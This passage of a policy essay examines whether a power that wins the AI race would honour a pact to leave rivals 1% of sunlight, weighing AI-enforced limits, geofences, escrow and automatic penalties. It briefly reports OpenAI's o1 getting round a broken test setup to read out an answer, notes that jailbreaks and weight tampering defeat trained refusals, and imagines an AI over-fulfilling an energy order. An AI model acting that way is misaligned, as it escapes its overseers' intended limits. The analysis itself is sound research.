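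If seven firms in the leading country could launch collectors, and each had an independent 5% chance a year of exceeding its limit, the chance of at least one breach would be about 30% in any year (1 − 0.95⁷) and about 97% over ten years. A government could lower these odds by controlling its firms more tightly, but that control would also help it break the agreement itself if it later chose to. The government might also keep what a firm had taken, as Germany's did in East Africa after first discouraging the colonisers.

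## What the leader's own values would leave in force

Whether a government hands back what one of its firms has taken depends partly on whether it wants to. Its own wishes would be the only restraint left if its soldiers and engineers were machines that follow orders, no official or company could refuse it, and no other state could hurt it now or expected to catch up later. Forethought's note on world government describes the first project to build superintelligence as being in much the same position. The project might give power back to others, for instance by publishing its models, but "that would be the project's choice".

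### A promise to leave 1%

Suppose the five powers had agreed, before any of them was ahead, that the winner would leave the other four 1% of the Sun's output. With a one-in-five chance of winning, each could expect to give up only 0.2% on average, but the winner now has to give up the full 1%. The other four would receive about 22 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth (0.01 divided by 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰).

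A leader with satiable aims, meaning wants that a limited amount of resources can satisfy, may lose nothing by keeping this promise. If security, comfort and a few grand projects would use a tenth of the Sun's output, the leader can leave 1% to the others and still have 89% to spare. A leader with insatiable aims values each added unit of energy as much as the one before, perhaps because it wants as many people as possible to live or wants the largest possible empire. Keeping the promise means losing 1% of everything it could have. Many leaders would fall in between. If the value of a share is its square root, as in some of the earlier examples, leaving the others 1% reduces the total value to the leader by 0.5%. With the tenth root, the reduction is 0.1%.

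A leader would not necessarily spare even so little. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point about superintelligent AI in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Leaving Earth its sunlight would mean giving up the same fraction of the AI's income as $77 is of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault's wealth doesn't mean that he will send anyone $77, because he also has to want to. Trade might not help either. Someone who hopes to earn the $77 by selling him a cookie has to offer it more cheaply than anyone else, and people on Earth probably couldn't use the sunlight to make anything a superintelligence values more than what it could make itself with the same sunlight.

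Scaled to Arnault's fortune, the 1% promise would cost $1.7 billion. Yudkowsky's argument applies to a state too, since a low cost lets a weak motive prevail but doesn't create one. But a human government is more likely to have that motive than the AI he has in mind, which doesn't care about people at all. Few governments would be wholly indifferent to whether four other nations lived or died.

However, kindness might not produce the promised 1%. Suppose an insatiable leader values its own share in proportion to its size and the others' share, x, at a√x, where a measures its concern for them. The formula uses a square root because the first units of energy keep people alive, while later ones only make them richer. The leader does best by leaving them a²/4 of the Sun's output. If a is 0.2, that is exactly 1%. If a is 0.02, it is 0.01%, which breaks the promise but still gives the others about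 220,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Keeping them alive would take far less. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight falling on Earth, would be enough for everyone alive.

The agreement doesn't appear in this formula, so the leader would leave the same amount if nobody had signed it. If a is 0.02, the leader would keep the promise only if it also valued keeping its word, at about 0.8% of what the Sun's whole output is worth to it. It wouldn't be absurd for a government to care that much about honesty, but an insatiable leader would have to give up about 22 million Earths' worth of sunlight to keep its word.

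Even a leader with satiable aims might break the promise if it wanted safety. The others' 1% would give them about 220 billion times the energy people now produce, and the leader could worry about what they might build with it.

Realists disagree about how much a state needs to feel safe. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, a January 2026 essay, argues for "restraint", meaning fewer military commitments and more attention to the economy. This policy draws on defensive realism, which holds that states can usually be secure without dominating others. On this view, a gap between the United States and a rival matters only if it is large enough to endanger American security. A leader that thought this way would have satiable aims and could probably tolerate the others' 1%. But the essay advises the United States to think this way and doesn't predict that it will. It also says the Trump administration's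 overseas raids and threats to seize territory are inconsistent with restraint.

### How a leader's aims could change

Yudkowsky doubts that modest aims would last. If a lazy person could build tireless servants, doing so might be the laziest option. Similarly, a government content with a tenth of the Sun's output might order its AI to make sure that the country never ran short of energy, and taking all the sunlight might be the AI's surest way to obey.

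He also argues that people who seem to have no great ambitions have never had the chance to rule the universe, so their conduct is poor evidence of what they would do if they had it. He adds that some actor will usually go further than the rest, just as some people keep building companies after others have earned a million dollars and stopped. The second argument has some force, because the state that wins a race for AI may well be the one that wanted dominance most.

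His evidence that AI systems themselves will push for more is thinner. In a security test, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into software that had failed to start. It found another flaw, started the software itself and read out the answer. This is good evidence that training can make a model persist at a task, but such persistence is very different from wanting all the sunlight.

Patell and Guest discuss a broader form of this worry, the type shift problem. An actor's aims may change once it has power, so evidence of its present intentions may no longer apply. New people may take office, the same people may come to want different things, or power may corrupt them. No official has ever held as much power as a decisive strategic advantage would confer, so other states may assume the worst.

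In their model, a rival that is sure the leader is restrained today must still consider the chance that the leader will turn aggressive before it can dominate. With the earlier figures, the rival attacks if that chance is above 30%. If the leader has a 5% chance of turning aggressive each year, the cumulative chance passes 30% after seven years.

Patell and Guest present this as a way for tied hands to fail, which seems too strong. A penalty large enough to deter an aggressive leader would also deter a restrained leader that later turned aggressive, unless its new aims made domination worth more than before. A change of aims therefore does the most damage to promises that depend on the leader's character. Other states need not predict who will succeed the leader if the penalty would deter the worst likely successor.

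An agreement about sunlight would have to survive a very large number of successive leaders. Even if the chance of a leader turning against the promise were only 0.1% a year, it is more likely than not that one would do so within 700 years. A later government might restore the light, provided that those who lost it had survived.

Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, and using regular diplomacy to check that the leader's aims haven't changed. They concede that such officials might behave differently with much more power. Forethought's note recommends that a coalition of democracies run the project, so that if one government became more authoritarian the others could oppose it. Each country's voting power would be fixed, so that no country could outvote the rest by quickly creating millions of digital citizens. Such a coalition would be less vulnerable to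 a change in one member's aims, but its members could still agree to take the outsiders' 1%.

### Limits built into AI systems

The leader could also bind itself before its aims changed, with a foreclosure guarantee that made a breach nearly impossible rather than merely harmful to the leader. For AI, Patell and Guest consider a guarantee that the leader's systems lack dangerous abilities, or one that they would refuse to use such abilities no matter who gave the order.

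To make AI systems refuse to violate other countries' sovereignty, developers could write respect for that sovereignty into a model specification, which describes how a system should behave, and train their systems to follow it. The leader could also limit what its AI systems are able to do by running them on chips designed to enforce restrictions, though this technology might take several years to develop.

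To keep the 1% promise, the leader's AI systems would have to be able to build solar collectors but refuse to build any that shaded the others' share. Limiting the systems' abilities would not suit the promise, because the leader is entitled to collect the other 99% and needs AI that can build the collectors.

Refusals by AI systems are unreliable. Users have often persuaded these systems to do things that developers had trained them not to do. The leader would also hold the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who holds them can cheaply remove this training.

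The other powers would therefore have to verify that nobody had altered the systems they knew about, and that the leader had no secret ones. To rule out secret systems, they might need to track large amounts of computing power throughout the leader's territory. A leader that wanted to protect its technology would resist this even if it intended to keep its word.

Inventions with more than one use are another problem. An AI system that refused to design weapons might make discoveries that people could turn into weapons without its help. Patell and Guest note that a guarantee broad enough to prevent this could also block much useful research. The problem is worse for a space agreement, because a breach needs no special technology. A factory on Mercury that makes mirrors for the leader's 99% could also make them for the last 1%, and once it was running, the leader might not need the AI that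 designed it.

The guarantee must also survive each time a new AI system replaces the old one. AI already helps to develop its successors, so each system would have to refuse to help build one that lacked the limit. If each replacement had a 99% chance of preserving the limit, the chance that it survived 50 replacements would be only about 61%.

A limit that did survive could be dangerous. People may need to change an AI system's goals to correct a fault, and Patell and Guest warn that the power to make its behaviour permanent would also let someone lock in bad principles. Forethought's essay on improving the future proposes that new laws and institutions should expire after a set time, perhaps 20 years, unless people renew them. It gives the use of space resources as a case where nobody is yet wise enough to choose permanent rules. That is reasonable advice for five equal powers, but a leader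 that no longer wanted to share could let the rule expire, so the other four would want a guarantee that still bound it.

### Shields, deposits and automatic penalties

An active shield is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, discussed the idea in 1987. If most of the leader's weapons worked this way, the leader could defend itself but could not easily disarm its rivals. Other states would have to be sure that the leader couldn't remove the restriction or build a second arsenal that lacked it.

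Active shields would also have to recognise an attack correctly. The owner might fake an attack to unlock its weapons, while an enemy might conceal a real one to keep them locked. Each side would have reason to argue for rules it secretly knew how to fool. States already fit locks to nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use, such as by a rogue officer, but the government can still fire them.

A geofence, which disables a system when it enters a forbidden area, is simpler, because the system only has to determine its location. It could work quite well for the 1% promise. A band extending about 0.6 degrees above and below the plane of Earth's orbit, as seen from the Sun, receives 1% of the Sun's light. At Earth's distance, the band is about 3 million kilometres tall. Every orbit around the Sun crosses that plane twice, so each collector would need controls that turned it edge-on to the Sun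 whenever it was about to shade the band.

The other four powers could check compliance by measuring the sunlight in the band, which would be much easier than inspecting AI systems. But their instruments would only detect a breach. To prevent one, they would also have to stop the leader from tampering with the controls or building collectors without them.

In escrow, a third party holds a deposit that the leader forfeits by breaking its promise. This would only increase what the leader loses from a breach. If the leader got the deposit back on a fixed date, it could take the sunlight the next day. The earlier idea of keeping AI chips abroad indefinitely avoids this problem. Alternatively, the third party could return the deposit some years after the leader reached a given level of AI. The other states could use those years to improve their own AI or negotiate a new settlement.

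To keep the deposit from becoming trivial, Patell and Guest suggest that it could grow with the leader's economy, or consist of things that AI can't make more abundant, such as treasured historical artifacts. Few governments seem likely to give up a large part of the Sun's output to save such artifacts. The third party could destroy the assets as soon as it saw a breach, so a leader trying to recover them by force would have to strike the other states and the third party at once. That would be harder than striking only one of them, but perhaps not much harder for a state that could disarm the world.

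Under automatic degradation, a system that detected credible evidence that the leader had broken its promise would lock or destroy some of the leader's most important assets. It might cut power to the leader's military data centres. Enforcement therefore wouldn't depend on a third party having the nerve to act. For the 1% promise, the trigger could be a sustained drop in the light reaching the reserved band.

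Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If any participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 and declared the sanctions back in force, but Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. Although the penalty was automatic under the deal, governments still had to carry it out. It also targeted Iran, which was much weaker than the states punishing it.

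A machine that carried out the penalty itself would avoid that weakness but might punish an innocent leader if a rival faked the evidence or the sensors failed. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, there would be about a 39% chance of at least one over 50 years. The leader would want a way to cancel a mistaken penalty, but it could use the same means to cancel a deserved one. It might also build new AI systems and weapons that the mechanism didn't cover. The parties could make building these another trigger, but they would then need to detect secret construction.

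None of these measures has to work perfectly to be useful. If other states expect to catch up, a guarantee that lasts until then may be enough. Patell and Guest also think combining several weak measures could reassure rivals when no single one would. That is more plausible if the measures would fail for different reasons, but a secret factory beyond the reach of inspectors could defeat a geofence, an AI guarantee and an automatic penalty all at once.

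### Whether a working device would refute realism

If a geofence held an overwhelming leader to its 1% promise, the third premise of the realist argument would be false, because something the leader did before winning would still restrain it afterwards. It is less clear whether realism itself would be wrong.

A realist could reply that the geofence restrained the leader by limiting its power, and would have worked just as well if the leader had never promised anything. On this view, a leader that can't shade the band doesn't have overwhelming power over it. Patell and Guest see a similar ambiguity in chips that verifiably prevent a state from turning advanced AI into strategic capabilities. One could say that this state is holding back from using a decisive strategic advantage or that it doesn't have one, and they think the difference is partly a matter of definition.

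This reply is sound, but it doesn't show that earlier agreements would have no effect. The five powers would have negotiated the limit, paid for the controls and inspected them while they were roughly equal. Without that agreement, the winner would have taken all the sunlight. The agreement would preserve the effect of the old balance of power after the balance itself had gone. Realism would explain why the geofence worked when a promise alone would have failed, but that wouldn't make the treaty void.

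Two proposals from RAND researchers rely more on keeping a balance of power than on binding a winner. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says the United States and China could promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, but only as a baseline. He mostly emphasises resilience, such as dispersing and hardening AI facilities, and each side's ability to retaliate. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter new enemy weapons, whatever course the technology takes.

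Both proposals would preserve outside enforcement, which realists think is what makes states comply. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with no single moment at which one state could dominate the rest. States would then have time to adjust and might never need a way to bind a winner. If he is wrong, retaliation might fail, and little would back the winner's promises.

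A state would be most willing to accept a binding device while it was unsure of winning, because the device would also bind its rivals. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to the most ambitious devices today, and they are not sure that it should. The technology also doesn't exist yet. By the time engineers can build reliable geofences for solar collectors, one of the five powers may already be so far ahead that it no longer needs the bargain. It might still agree if its aims were satiable, since it would lose little or nothing by giving up 1%, but a leader with insatiable aims would have strong reason to refuse.
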